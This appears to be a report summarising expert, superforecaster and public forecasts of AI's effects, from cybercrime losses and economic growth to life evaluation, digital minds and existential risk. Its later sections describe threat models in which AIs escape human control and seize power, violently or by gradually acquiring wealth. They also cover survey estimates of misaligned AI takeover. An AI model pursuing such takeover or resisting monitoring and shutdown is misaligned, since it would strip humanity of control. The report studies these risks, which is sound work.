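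Assuming rapid AI progress, the median expert gave roughly a 25% chance that the number reaches four or more and a 5% chance that it reaches five or more. FRI interprets four as meaning that two of today's eight largest democracies (the United States, Germany, Japan, the United Kingdom, India, France, Italy and Canada) will have become authoritarian.

"Authoritarian" is the lowest of the EIU's four categories, so a democracy would have to decline a long way to count. A country whose elections became unfair but still gave the opposition some chance might only fall to the category above, "hybrid", so the 25% leaves out a good deal of democratic decline. It also includes dictatorships that might last only a few years, so it is not an estimate of the chance of a permanent one.

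Panellists who expected more authoritarian countries argued that rapid progress would strengthen tools of surveillance, censorship and repression. They also thought it would widen the range of political outcomes, mostly in an undemocratic direction. This could explain why a substantial risk appears in the rapid scenario even though the panel's central forecast, with no scenario specified, is for little change.

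As with the forecasts of catastrophe, AI need not be the cause. The question is about what happens to governments if AI progresses rapidly, so a democracy that collapses for reasons unrelated to technology would count.

### Cybercrime

Cybercrime is easier to forecast because past losses have been recorded. Victims of cyber-enabled crime in the United States reported losses of nearly $21 billion to the FBI for 2025, about twice the $10.3 billion reported for 2022. FRI asked how large the reported losses would be in later years.

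| Losses reported to the FBI, median expert forecast | Slow progress by 2030 | Rapid progress by 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $25 billion | $31 billion |
| 2028 | $35 billion | $50 billion |
| 2031 | $46 billion | $70 billion |

The 2031 figure is about 52% higher after rapid progress. In that scenario, the experts gave a one in four chance that losses would reach $93 billion or more.

Many panellists thought AI-assisted deception would cause much of the increase, through deepfakes, automated selection of victims and personalised messages. Those who forecast high losses argued that AI helps attackers more than defenders, who have to protect old computer systems and people who make mistakes.

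Even so, the median forecasts imply that losses will grow more slowly than they have recently. Reported losses grew by about 27% a year between 2022 and 2025. The forecasts imply growth of about 14% a year from 2025 to 2031 if AI progress is slow, and 22% if it is rapid. If losses kept growing at the 2022–2025 rate, they would reach about $87 billion in 2031, well above the median forecast for rapid progress. The experts may have expected better defences, doubted that such fast growth could last, or given too little weight to the recent trend.

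The median expert expected losses in 2026 to be $6 billion higher if AI progress by 2030 turned out to be rapid. AI that doesn't exist until 2030 can't be used to steal money in 2026, so this again shows that the difference between the scenarios is not purely an effect of AI progress. Panellists presumably took rapid progress by 2030 as a sign that AI was already advancing quickly in 2026, or that criminals were already using it more effectively.

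All these amounts depend on how many victims report their losses. A campaign that encouraged more people to contact the FBI would raise the total even if crime did not increase.

### Government restrictions on new models

Finally, FRI asked when the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds. The median expert gave a 25% chance that this would happen by 2028, 50% by 2030 and 75% by 2034. The median superforecaster also gave a 50% chance by 2030.

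Panellists who expected an early restriction cited Anthropic's voluntary decision to hold back its Mythos model as evidence that AI had become dangerously capable. They also thought the EU might act first, using powers under Article 93 of its AI Act that were due to take effect in August 2026.

Panellists who expected a later date argued instead that if companies hold back dangerous models themselves, governments have less reason to step in. They also argued that governments usually regulate how people use a technology rather than whether a company may release it.

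On 12 June 2026, two days after the survey closed, the US government ordered the suspension of all foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. FRI ruled that this did not count, because the question was about initial release and Anthropic had already released both models. The order gives both groups some support. A major government intervened far sooner than the median forecast of 2030 might suggest, but it limited who could use the models after their release, much as the panellists who expected a later date had argued.

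## Health, income and life satisfaction

From 16 June to 7 July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked the same panel about AI's possible benefits. If AI progress is rapid, the median expert expects far fewer deaths from infectious disease, longer lives and faster economic growth. But the median forecaster in every group and scenario expects people around the world to rate their lives only slightly higher than they do now, if at all.

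### Fewer deaths and longer lives

| Median expert forecast | In 2023 | Slow progress by 2030 | Rapid progress by 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria in 2050 | About 2.5 million | 1.65 million | 500,000 |
| US life expectancy in 2100 | 79 years | 85 years | 95 years |

The two disease forecasts differ by about 1.15 million deaths a year. They imply that deaths would fall by about 1.5% a year from 2023 to 2050 under slow progress and by nearly 6% a year under rapid progress. Superforecasters and the public also expected fewer deaths under rapid progress, but their forecasts differed less between the two scenarios.

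Many panellists doubted that treatments AI discovers would matter much in the near term. They thought these diseases still kill so many people because of poverty and inadequate health systems. Several others thought AI could save lives indirectly, by reducing poverty in the regions where most of the deaths occur.

Life expectancy here means the average lifespan of someone who faced a single year's death rates at every age. In the United States it rose by about 13 years between 1946 and 2023. The forecasts for 2100 cover the same length of time, 77 years. They add six years under slow progress, less than half the earlier gain, and 16 under rapid progress, about three more than the earlier gain. The ten-year difference between the scenarios therefore has more to do with a low forecast for slow progress than with a very high one for rapid progress. The slow-progress forecast may be low partly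 because fewer Americans now die young, so further gains have to come mostly from keeping old people alive.

Many panellists expected gains in life expectancy to vary with income. Optimists thought AI would tackle the leading causes of death in ways that could benefit most Americans. Others argued that the US could gain years just by catching up with Monaco and San Marino, where people live longer.

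In the previous survey, the median expert gave a 10% chance of an AI-related catastrophe by 2100 if progress is rapid. That is compatible with a life expectancy of 95, because a 10% chance of disaster only slightly moves a forecaster's median estimate, the point with half of the probability on either side.

### Growth in rich and poor countries

Advanced economies have grown by about 2% a year over the past two decades. The median expert expects them to grow by 5% in 2050 if AI progress is rapid. Emerging and developing economies averaged nearly 6% growth in the 2000s and grew by 4.4% in 2025. The median expert expects them to grow by close to 6% in 2050, even with rapid AI progress.

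Poorer countries would still grow faster than rich ones, but by about one percentage point instead of the recent 2.4. With a one-point gap, their output would take more than 70 years to double relative to that of rich countries, compared with about 30 years with a gap of 2.4 points.

Some panellists argued that AI would close off the usual route out of poverty, in which workers move from less productive jobs to more productive ones. They also thought that robots and AI could bring manufacturing back to rich countries.

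### Forecasts for the American economy

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026; National Bureau of Economic Research working paper 35046) reports an FRI survey with more detailed questions about the United States. The respondents were economists, AI specialists from industry and policy, superforecasters and members of the public. They took about eight hours on average to complete the survey, which ended in February 2026 and used the same three scenarios as LEAP.

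Participants also gave the probability that a panel of experts in 2030 would choose each scenario most often. On average, economists gave slow progress 39%, moderate progress 47% and rapid progress 14%. The average for rapid progress was 13% among superforecasters, 16% among AI specialists and 18% among the public.

The table shows the median forecasts for 2050. Growth is the annual average for 2045–2049.

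| | Latest figure | Economists | AI specialists | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth, no scenario specified | 2.4% | 2.5% | 3.0% | 2.5% | 2.8% |
| Growth, rapid progress | | 3.5% | 5.3% | 4.0% | 4.5% |
| Adults in the labour force, no scenario specified | 62.6% | 58.3% | 60% | 58.2% | 60% |
| Adults in the labour force, rapid progress | | 55% | 54% | 54.6% | 57.7% |
| Wealth owned by the richest 10%, no scenario specified | 71.2% | 75% | 75% | 74.5% | 75% |
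| Wealth owned by the richest 10%, rapid progress | | 80% | 80% | 75% | 80% |

Economists gave moderate or rapid progress a combined chance of 61%, yet they expected growth to stay close to its recent rate. Their forecasts for the years up to 2030 show how the two views fit together. The median economist expected growth of 2.0% with slow progress, 2.6% with moderate progress and 3.3% with rapid progress. Weighting these by the average probabilities gives:

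0.386 × 2.0% + 0.474 × 2.6% + 0.140 × 3.3% ≈ 2.5%

This matches economists' median forecast of 2.5% when the question specified no scenario. Rapid progress adds little to the total because economists thought it unlikely and didn't expect it to transform growth.

In their written reasons, economists most often argued that new technologies take decades to spread, as electricity, cars and personal computers did. They also mentioned trade wars, an ageing population and shortages of energy and chips. Even the 3.5% growth they forecast under rapid progress is below the 4.06% that the US averaged from 1951 to 1973. But the population grew faster in those years, so growth per person could be higher than it was then.

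The economists were still more optimistic than most official forecasters. Karger and colleagues compared the economists' forecasts with nine government and private ones for 2025–2029, eight of which put growth between 1.9% and 2.1%. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) uses a model instead of a survey. In the mildest of its three scenarios, AI adds less than half a percentage point to growth by 2030, which is roughly the difference between the economists' 2.5% and the official forecasts.

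### Work and inequality

The labour force consists of people who have a job or are looking for one. Economists expected it to include 59.2% of adults in 2050 after slow progress and 55% after rapid progress. Karger and colleagues attribute the difference of 4.2 percentage points to AI. The US has about 270 million civilians aged 16 and over, so this comes to:

0.042 × 270 million ≈ 11 million

They round it to 10 million lost jobs and warn that, as with the forecasts of catastrophe, the difference between the scenarios is not purely an effect of AI.

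Forecasts of unemployment change much less. Assuming rapid progress, economists expected a rate of 6% in 2050 and AI specialists expected 8%. People who stop looking for work no longer count as unemployed, so a large fall in employment may barely raise this rate. Neither measure shows whether people left work because they could afford to or because nobody would hire them.

Economists also expected the mix of jobs to change. If AI progressed rapidly, they thought skilled trades and industrial work would shrink from 13% of the labour force to 8% by 2050, while care and service work would grow from 46% to 57%. They expected white-collar jobs to stay at about 20%, which is surprising given how much office work AI can do in that scenario.

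If the richest 10% of households owned 80% of the country's wealth, it would be the highest concentration since the late 1930s. Superforecasters were the only group that expected rapid progress to add almost nothing to wealth concentration.

In economists' forecasts, the typical household also gains much less than the economy as a whole. They expected inflation-adjusted median household income to rise 24% if AI progress is rapid, from $80,610 in 2023 to $100,000 in 2050. Their growth forecasts imply that the economy would more than double over the same period. Some of that growth would come from a larger population, but economists also expected workers' share of business output to fall from about 55% to 45%. AI specialists expected faster growth than economists did, but a lower median income of $95,000.

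### How the team checked and weighted the answers

Karger and colleagues tested whether each person's forecasts were consistent. Someone who expects growth of 2%, 3% and 5% in the three scenarios can't sensibly expect 1% overall, because one of the scenarios has to happen. The team also flagged very large or small numbers that might be typing errors, and forecasts in which AI had the opposite effect from the one most people expected. Economists, AI specialists and superforecasters were invited to review their flagged answers and could keep any they had intended. The team then excluded a person's forecasts for an outcome only if the overall figure still lay outside the range of that person's forecasts for the three scenarios.

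These checks changed the medians only slightly, usually towards lower growth. Asking people to reconsider because they disagree with the majority could pull forecasts towards the consensus, but any such effect seems to have been small.

The team did not ask members of the public to review their answers. As a result, the growth forecasts in the table come from 261 of the 401 public participants, compared with 64 of the 69 economists. The public's medians therefore cover only people who gave consistent and complete answers, and these people may think differently from the rest.

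Only about 3% of the experts the team contacted completed the survey. The economists among them were less experienced than those invited, and 35% were from North America, compared with 55% of invitees. The team therefore gave more weight to economists from underrepresented groups.

This lowered economists' forecasts for 2050 after rapid AI progress, from 4.0% to 3.5% for growth and from 58% to 55% for the share of adults in the labour force. Three percentage points is about eight million people, so the estimate of 10 million lost jobs may depend a good deal on how the team weighted the answers of about 60 economists.

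### Medians and tails

Both surveys also collected forecasts of less likely outcomes on either side of each forecaster's middle estimate. In the LEAP survey, the median expert gave a one in ten chance that advanced economies would grow by at least 10% in 2050 if AI progress is rapid, and the same chance that emerging and developing economies would grow by at least 11%.

Growth of 10% a year would raise incomes quickly. The table shows what would happen to an income of $50,000 if growth continued for ten years, the population stayed the same and everyone's income rose in line with output.

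| Annual growth | Income after ten years |
|---|---|
| 2%, the recent rate | About $61,000 |
| 5%, the median forecast for rapid progress | About $81,000 |
| 10%, the one in ten chance | About $130,000 |

At 10% annual growth, incomes would double roughly every seven years, instead of every 35 at the recent rate. But the experts gave a one in ten chance of such growth in 2050, not over a whole decade. Their forecasts of inequality also suggest that most people's incomes would rise more slowly than output.

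Some experts may expect an outcome that the median expert considers extreme. A quarter of the AI specialists surveyed by Karger and colleagues gave 10% or more as their middle estimate of US growth in 2050 after rapid AI progress.

Forecasters who expected very fast growth also tended to expect far fewer people to work. About a quarter of economists thought rapid progress would bring growth of at least 5% by 2030. Their median forecast was that 46.6% of adults would be in the labour force in 2050, compared with 58% among the other economists. Among superforecasters, the figures were 30% and 59%, although only ten expected such fast growth. A government that prepared only for the median forecast would not be ready for high output with little paid work.

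Cunningham argued in 2025 that people disagree about AI's economic effects mainly because they disagree about how fast AI will improve. Karger and colleagues tested this by breaking down the total variation in economists' growth forecasts for 2030 by source. Disagreement about growth within a given scenario accounted for 16.1% of the variation, and disagreement about AI progress for 0.3%. Nearly all the rest came from each economist's own uncertainty.

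A simpler calculation shows why disagreement about AI progress matters so little here. A quarter of economists gave slow progress a probability of about 17% or less, and another quarter gave it 60% or more. Moving those 43 points from slow to moderate progress would raise expected growth by only:

0.43 × (2.6% − 2.0%) ≈ 0.26 percentage points

By contrast, when economists all assumed moderate progress, the middle half of their forecasts still ranged from 2.2% to 3.0%. Some of this spread may come from disagreement about AI, because each scenario is broad. One economist might picture AI that barely qualifies as rapid progress, and another AI that far exceeds that threshold.

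### Why life evaluation hardly changes

The world's average life evaluation was 5.44 out of 10 in 2025 and has barely changed in more than a decade. In most groups and scenarios, LEAP's median forecasts rise only to about 5.5 or 5.6 by 2040. No group's median exceeds 6.1 in any scenario.

Panellists often cited this trend's stability. They saw no strong reason to think AI would change the world average, since the 2008 financial crisis, the COVID-19 pandemic and recent inflation had done little to change it. This is a sensible starting point for a forecast, but those events were mostly temporary and harmful, so they are weak evidence about the effect of a lasting rise in health and income.

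Some panellists thought the wealth from AI would not be widely shared, and some feared that AI could cause a "crisis in human purpose". The American forecasts support both concerns. If median household income rises by only 24% while the economy more than doubles, most people will receive a small part of the gains. Many would also leave paid work, which gives people status, company and a routine as well as money.

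Americans' average life evaluation was 6.72 in 2024. For 2050, economists expected 6.7 after slow AI progress and 6.5 after rapid progress. The public instead expected 6.6 after slow progress and 6.9 after rapid progress. Superforecasters expected 7.0 however fast AI progressed.

The forecasts behind these medians varied widely. A quarter of AI specialists expected a score of 5.2 or lower in 2050 after rapid progress, which would be a large fall, while another quarter expected at least 7.2. Their median of 6.5 is close to today's score partly because the optimistic and pessimistic forecasts balance out.

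The forecasts are also for different years. LEAP's figures of 5.5 to 5.6 are for 2040, ten years before the disease forecasts and sixty before those for life expectancy, so many of the expected health gains would not yet have happened. In the 2023 study, the concerned group gave a 38% chance to a future with a median country score above 8, but that forecast was for 2100.

### What the 0-to-10 scale may miss

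Poll respondents imagine a ladder on which the top step, 10, is the best possible life for them and the bottom step, 0, is the worst, then choose the step they are on. Each person decides what the best possible life would be, and that idea can change. If AI made it normal to reach 95 in good health, people might start to imagine something even better and stay on the same step. A flat average could therefore mean that life had not improved, or that it had improved and people's expectations had risen too.

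Saving lives also barely changes the average. Someone saved from malaria adds one more answer to the poll, and if that person is poor, the answer may lower the average. Longer lives have little effect on it either. If two Americans both rate their lives at 6.5, and one dies at 79 and the other at 95, the second has 16 more years of life, but they give the same score in any year when both are alive.

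FRI also asked how much money American chatbot users would want in return for giving up AI for a month. The median expert predicted an average of about $450 for 2026 and, if progress is rapid, $1,500 for 2030 (equivalent to $18,000 a year). Panellists noted that a minority of heavy users pulls this average up, so a typical user would probably accept much less.

People can value a technology this highly without rating their lives any higher. In experiments in 2019, which used different methods from FRI's, participants valued search engines at about $17,530 a year. The world's average life evaluation was flat at the time. Someone who relies on a technology may want a lot of money to give it up, but take it for granted when asked about their life as a whole.

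## Loss of human control, lasting dictatorship and AI minds

Deaths, incomes and life satisfaction are much easier to measure than whether humans have lost control of the world, a dictatorship has become permanent or a computer has begun to suffer. Forecasts of these last three outcomes depend heavily on how the question is worded, so two people who expect the same events may give very different answers.

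### When AI displaces humans

Some participants and early readers of FRI's 2023 study thought the main danger was an AI takeover, whether or not it killed many people. FRI therefore asked participants by what year, if ever, they expected to agree that AI had displaced humans as the main force shaping the future. The median answer was 2045 in the concerned group and 2450 among the skeptics. Three of the eleven skeptics answered "never", and one person in each group gave no answer.

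Rosenberg and colleagues interpret a skeptic's answer of "never" to mean that the skeptic thought displacement was less than 50% likely ever to happen. On the same interpretation, an answer of 2045 means that the respondent thought displacement would more likely than not happen by that year.

This makes the concerned group's answers rather surprising. Its median probability that any of the six bad outcomes would happen by 2100 was only 35%, which leaves 65% for futures without them. If someone held both median views, the chance of displacement by 2045 with none of the bad outcomes by 2100 would be at least:

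50% + 65% − 100% = 15%

The true figure could be a good deal higher, because some of the bad outcomes, such as people using AI to do harm, don't require AI to be in charge. The calculation is rough because it combines medians from different questions, but it suggests that even people very worried about AI did not equate losing control with disaster.

Some of the skeptics made a similar distinction. One expected a vastly superintelligent AI to take power, and said they would usually be upset if it didn't. This person thought AI would absorb human values because developers would train it on human data and build each generation on earlier ones. Another skeptic worried about the transition, when AIs would have growing control over people but would not yet be obviously superior to them. This skeptic compared the transition to the "Thucydides trap", the danger of war when a rising power threatens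 to displace a ruling one. Partly because of this worry, they raised their forecast of existential catastrophe from 0.4% to 1.1%.

A concerned participant with the alias Teshi expected humans to lose control by default once AI became much more capable than they are. AI's aims would then shape the planet more than human aims, much as human aims now shape it more than those of other mammals.

FRI calls its own question "highly imperfect". Humans might freely choose to follow the advice of AI systems, which could count as displacement even if everyone was pleased with the result. The question is also ambiguous if humans and AI merge. If people added more and more AI to their brains over several generations, one forecaster might say that AI had displaced humans, while another might say that humans had changed.

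The comparison with other species is also imprecise. The benchmark is the power that people held over other species in 2023, but that power was far greater over dairy cows than over mosquitoes. Participants also decide for themselves when they would agree with the statement, so no outside panel could settle a dispute between them.

These ambiguities may explain some of the "never" answers, but the 405-year gap between the medians probably reflects a real disagreement about how powerful AI will become. Most skeptics thought powerful AI very likely by 2100, so their median of 2450 suggests they expected humans to stay in charge for centuries after building it.

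FRI also asked about a possible early sign of lost control: an AI influencing the result of a democratic election by 2030 without human direction. The median skeptic thought this 0.4% likely, but would raise their forecast of existential catastrophe from 0.1% to 1.5% if it happened.

### Takeovers that people survive

The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt objected to FRI's main definition of existential catastrophe, which covers only extinction and unrecoverable collapse. He thought this definition captured about a quarter of the existential catastrophe he expected from AI takeovers. In his view, AIs that took power would probably run a rapidly growing economy and keep some humans alive, so neither output nor population would fall far enough to meet the definition.

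If he is right, the published figures could be far too low as estimates of takeover. Someone who shared his view and gave 10% under FRI's definition would put the full risk at about 40%.

In one of his scenarios, AIs escape human control and seize power by force, killing hundreds of millions or billions of people. The AIs let a reasonable number of people survive and eventually give the survivors a tiny share of all resources, perhaps a billionth or a trillionth. They might do this out of a small amount of kindness. Because the AIs control resources far beyond Earth, even that share could support an enormous human population, including people who exist as computer simulations.

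In another scenario, AIs gain legal rights after some negotiation and compete peacefully in the economy, with no mass killing. They respect the clearest kinds of property but not, for example, humanity's claim to space. Through their work they gradually acquire most of the world's wealth and power.

Greenblatt counts both the peaceful scenario and the violent takeover as existential catastrophes because humanity loses control of nearly everything it might have had. He accepts that people may disagree about how bad the peaceful scenario is, since everyone alive at the time could still have a full and comfortable life. It might count as flourishing on FRI's list of eleven outcomes. The violent takeover would count as the loss of half the population if the AIs killed enough people. Otherwise, its place on the list would depend mainly on how the survivors rated their lives.

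FRI replied that it had originally wanted a definition closer to Ord's, which includes unrecoverable dystopia. After several interviews with experts, it still had no satisfactory way to decide whether such a dystopia had occurred, and "destruction of humanity's long-term potential" was even harder to judge. Its advisers from the concerned side thought extinction and collapse would cover enough of what worried them, so FRI left out the other outcomes.

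The concerned participants' answers give this decision some support. The one who put about 10% on a takeover without extinction put 55% on existential catastrophe as FRI defined it. The definition covered roughly 55 of that person's 65 percentage points, or 85%, compared with a quarter of Greenblatt's total. The group's median probability that AI would kill more than 60% of humanity was also high, at 32%. Greenblatt acknowledged that the group seemed to disagree with him. They disagree about what AIs would do with people after a takeover, and a single figure for extinction and collapse doesn't show that.

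Greenblatt suggested that future surveys count AIs as in control if they could easily kill or torture humans should they want to. FRI thought this was a helpful direction. On its own, this test would also count AIs that people had willingly given power and that treated people well. Greenblatt therefore added the condition that either people never intended these AIs to succeed them, or the people who appointed them would later wish they had kept control or chosen better AIs.

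The addition excludes many of the good outcomes that were a problem for FRI's displacement question, but it is hard to apply because someone would have to decide what the people who handed over power would have thought of the result, possibly long after they had died.

### Earlier surveys of takeover

Earlier surveys used broader definitions, which can include a takeover that people survive but also include futures that few people would call a takeover.

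In May 2021, Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety group, sent two questions to about 117 people working on long-term risks from AI. The first asked how likely it was that the overall value of the future would be "drastically less than it could have been" because of too little technical research on AI safety. The second asked how likely the same outcome was because of AI systems that don't do what the people deploying them intended. Among the 44 people who replied, the median answer was 20% to the first question and 30% to the second.

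The respondents did not all have the same futures in mind. One said the phrase could describe either a ruined world or one that is far better than today's but could have been better still, and tried to give an estimate between the two. Another answered 50% to the question about AI's behaviour but said a narrower reading would lower this to about 15%. The higher figure included futures in which nobody ever develops AI advanced enough to bring about the best outcomes, although FRI's 2023 list counts the absence of powerful AI as a separate outcome.

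Clarke, Carlier and Schuett surveyed a similar group in 2021, and 75 of the 135 researchers they contacted replied. They asked about any existential catastrophe that humanity could have avoided by developing, deploying or governing AI differently. Their definition explicitly includes a future in which people survive but use AI so badly that they fall permanently and drastically short of their potential. They confirmed that it also includes a nuclear war that a well-designed AI would have prevented if someone had built it. The median answer was 10% and the mean was 23%.

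A definition this broad should produce a higher probability than Bensinger's question about AI's behaviour, but the median was only a third as high. This may be partly because of who replied. MIRI staff gave especially high answers, and they were five of the 27 people who gave Bensinger their affiliation, compared with one of 43 in the other survey. Clarke and his colleagues' list of possible answers may also have made low answers look more normal, because it had fourteen options below 10% and only two above 90%.

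They then asked respondents to assume that an AI-related existential catastrophe had happened and to divide 100% among five scenarios and "other". Three of the scenarios involved AI systems with the wrong goals taking control of the future, and the median respondent gave these three a total of 50%. Respondents disagreed strongly about individual scenarios. The median for each was between 10% and 12.5%, but at least one person gave each of them 70% or more.

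In 2022, members of Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with strong track records, estimated the chance of a "misaligned AI takeover" by 2100. They assumed that no other catastrophe would happen before AI became advanced enough to plan and understand its strategic position. The combined forecast of eleven members was 25%, but individual forecasts ranged from 3% to 91.5%. The combined forecast of five members who had not been heavily involved in effective altruism before joining was 14%.

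Most of these forecasters had at least skimmed the same long report on power-seeking AI, and the group had discussed it section by section over several meetings. So they probably had a similar idea of what a takeover would involve, which makes the range of answers more striking.

The table shows how much the definitions differ. The two middle columns are judgements about how each one applies.

| Question | AI rules, but people live well | A human dictator rules for ever with obedient AI | Median or combined answer |
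|---|---|---|---|
| FRI, 2023: existential catastrophe by 2100 | Does not count | Does not count | 20% (concerned), 0.12% (skeptics) |
| FRI, 2023: AI displaces humans | Counts | Does not count | 2045 (concerned), 2450 (skeptics) |
| Bensinger: AI does not do what its deployers intended | Counts if the future is far worse than it could have been | Does not count | 30% |
| Clarke, Carlier and Schuett: avoidable existential catastrophe | Counts if humanity falls far short of its potential | Counts | 10% |
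| Samotsvety: misaligned AI takeover by 2100 | Probably counts | Does not count | 25% |

### Dictatorships that last

Most of these questions don't cover the danger of a dictator with perfectly obedient AI, because that AI would not have escaped human control. Bensinger's wording excludes this case because the AI does exactly what the person deploying it intended. One of his respondents answered 56% but said the figure would be 38% if they took the wording literally, because the people who deploy AI may themselves want things that make the future worse.

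Samotsvety's members also forecast the broader risk of any existential catastrophe caused by AI, which would include a permanent dictatorship. Their combined forecast was 38%, assuming that someone develops artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2070. Subtracting their 25% forecast for takeover doesn't give an estimate for dictatorship, because the two forecasts cover different periods and depend on different assumptions. The member who collected the answers said that catastrophes other than takeover affected his own forecast somewhat, but less than takeover did.

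The item on FRI's 2023 list closest to a lasting dictatorship is very low life evaluation caused mainly by people using AI to do harm. The concerned group gave this a 2% chance and the skeptics gave it 4%. The chance of a lasting dictatorship could be higher or lower than either figure.

The chance of a lasting dictatorship could be higher than FRI's figure because FRI's outcome requires people to be miserable. If a dictatorship's subjects were fed and entertained and rated their lives at 5 or 6, FRI would classify it with worlds much like today's. A regime that made life wretched in a third of all countries might not count either, because the measure depends on the median country. But the chance could be lower, since FRI's outcome includes regimes that collapse after a few years and harms unrelated to dictatorship. LEAP's forecasts of how many large economies will be authoritarian by 2040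 don't address whether those regimes would last either.

FRI probably had trouble defining a dystopia mainly because people disagree about what makes a society dystopian, whereas a collapse can be defined by measurable thresholds for output and population. Permanence was probably a smaller obstacle, since FRI was willing to require that a collapse last a million years, even though nobody could wait to check that.

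A survey could avoid part of this problem by asking about something more concrete, such as one government ruling most of humanity for a hundred years, which researchers could at least recognise if it happened. However, some regimes that met this test would fall in their second century, and a few might be popular.

### Digital minds

A world under AI control might contain digital minds, whose lives could also go well or badly. In *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) report forecasts that 67 people made in February and March 2025 about when computers will become capable of subjective experience and what may follow. Participants included 18 researchers on digital minds, 18 specialists in AI research or policy, seven professional forecasters and 20 philosophers, cognitive scientists and other academics. The other four claimed no specific expertise.

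In this survey, a digital mind is any computer system capable of subjective experience, whether a simulated human brain or a more familiar kind of AI system. Participants considered only digital minds whose capacity for welfare, meaning how well or badly life can go for them, is at least roughly as great as a typical human's. This excludes a computer with only a slight capacity for welfare, even if billions of copies were running.

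The median participant gave a 90% chance that digital minds are possible in principle. The group put the chance that someone will eventually create one at 73%.

| Digital minds exist by | Median probability | Average rise per year since the previous date |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 4.5% | |
| 2030 | 20% | 3.1 points |
| 2040 | 40% | 2 points |
| 2050 | 50% | 1 point |
| 2100 | 65% | 0.3 points |

The probability rises fastest in the first few years. Participants said they based their forecasts partly on the growing scale of AI systems, possible regulation and the risk that a catastrophe would come first. Many seem to have thought that if digital minds don't arrive within a few decades of rapid AI progress, something may be preventing them.

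The first of these dates has passed, but nobody can score the 4.5% forecast because there is no agreed test for consciousness. Experts could examine the same AI system and still disagree about whether it feels anything. The later forecasts will have the same problem unless experts agree on a test.

Caviola and Saad acknowledge that their sample probably leans towards people who consider digital minds likely or important. They recommend comparing it with a larger and more representative survey of AI researchers by Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues. In that survey, the median researcher gave a 50% chance that AI with subjective experience would exist by 2050, as did the median member of the US public. The 67 participants in the digital-minds survey gave the same date, but their question was harder to satisfy because it required welfare capacity to be at least human-sized. They were therefore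 probably somewhat more confident than AI researchers in general.

Most participants thought digital minds were unlikely to arrive before AGI. This may be because they were confident that AGI would come soon and much less certain about digital minds, rather than because they considered general intelligence necessary for consciousness.

For many of the remaining questions, participants assumed that the first digital mind would be an AI system based on machine learning and would exist by 2040. The survey's questionnaire, *Forecasting Digital Minds Takeoff Scenarios* (2025), uses "takeoff" for the change that might follow, in which digital minds collectively gain a significant capacity for welfare. Median estimates suggested that this collective capacity could equal that of a billion humans within five years of the first digital mind.

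That does not necessarily mean a billion minds. If each had a thousand times the capacity of a human, a million would be enough:

1,000,000 × 1,000 = 1 billion

Most participants doubted that minds with more than a thousand times human capacity would contribute much to the total within ten years. If they are right, the forecast implies very many digital minds, perhaps hundreds of millions.

A large capacity for welfare can mean a lot of happiness or a lot of suffering. Participants disagreed about which to expect, though they leaned slightly towards a positive balance. Optimists thought developers might design digital minds to be happy, or that the minds could modify themselves. Others expected developers to neglect welfare and users to mistreat the systems. Some worried about suffering during training, although most participants thought only a small share of total welfare would occur then.

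None of this would affect FRI's measure of life evaluation, because only humans answer the survey question. A world where people rated their lives at 9 while a billion digital minds suffered would count as flourishing on the 2023 list. The Delphi panel's categories of harm also left out harm to AI systems.

People may also find it hard to tell which systems are conscious. Participants expected only a minority of unconscious systems to claim consistently that they had experiences, and only a minority of digital minds to deny having them. Even so, if ten billion unconscious systems were in use and 1% made the false claim, 100 million systems would be making it.

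Participants expected the public to be divided over whether digital minds exist, and to underestimate their capacity for welfare. They thought basic protection from harm might gain moderate support within a decade of the first digital mind, but that support for full civil rights would remain limited. They had mixed views on whether a ban on creating digital minds until 2040 would be good, but leaned slightly towards thinking it would. Supporters thought a ban would give people time to prepare, while opponents feared that it would delay safeguards and that digital minds might then arrive when more was at stake.

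Protecting digital minds could also conflict with keeping humans in control. Monitoring an AI system and shutting it down may be sensible safety measures, but they could harm a system that has experiences. Giving such systems legal protection could make dangerous ones harder to restrain. Some participants saw ways to serve both aims, such as giving AI goals that people share, so that people have less need to control it by force. In Greenblatt's peaceful scenario, however, AIs that already have legal rights acquire most of the world's power.

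## How experts, superforecasters and the public differ, and why

Experts and superforecasters often agree about the next few years of AI, but experts think extinction is much more likely than superforecasters do. The American public is more pessimistic than AI experts about how AI will affect the country, jobs and people's own lives. But in LEAP's 2026 survey of harms, the public thought a deadly or very costly AI disaster by 2050 was about half as likely as experts and superforecasters did.

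### The 2022 tournament

FRI's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022, with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. About 30 of the experts specialised in AI, and the others worked on different threats or on existential risk in general. Participants made their own forecasts, then discussed and revised them in teams.

FRI could not wait until 2100 to award prizes for accuracy, so it used "reciprocal scoring" for the long-range questions. Participants also predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would answer, and those who came closest scored highest.

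Rose Hadshar, in a summary written with FRI, gives these median forecasts for AI:

| | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe, superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Catastrophe, AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Extinction, superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction, AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

A catastrophe again meant the death of more than 10% of humanity, and extinction included any fall in the population to below 5,000.

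The AI experts thought extinction by 2100 about eight times as likely as the superforecasters did, and catastrophe nearly six times as likely. Dividing each group's extinction figure by its catastrophe figure gives 25% for the experts and 18% for the superforecasters. This rough calculation suggests that the groups disagreed mainly about how likely an AI catastrophe was, and had fairly similar views on how often one would go on to kill almost everyone.

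Superforecasters thought a nuclear catastrophe by 2100 was more likely than an AI catastrophe (4% versus 2.13%). But they thought AI was about five times as likely as nuclear weapons to cause extinction, with a probability of 0.38%. Despite this low estimate, superforecasters, like experts, gave AI the largest share when FRI asked them to divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among different risks. Superforecasters put nuclear weapons first only when they divided $50 billion in a hypothetical world that spent nothing on such risks, and only in the survey after the tournament. Hadshar suggests that they thought AI was underfunded at the time.

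### Worry about AI and worry about everything else

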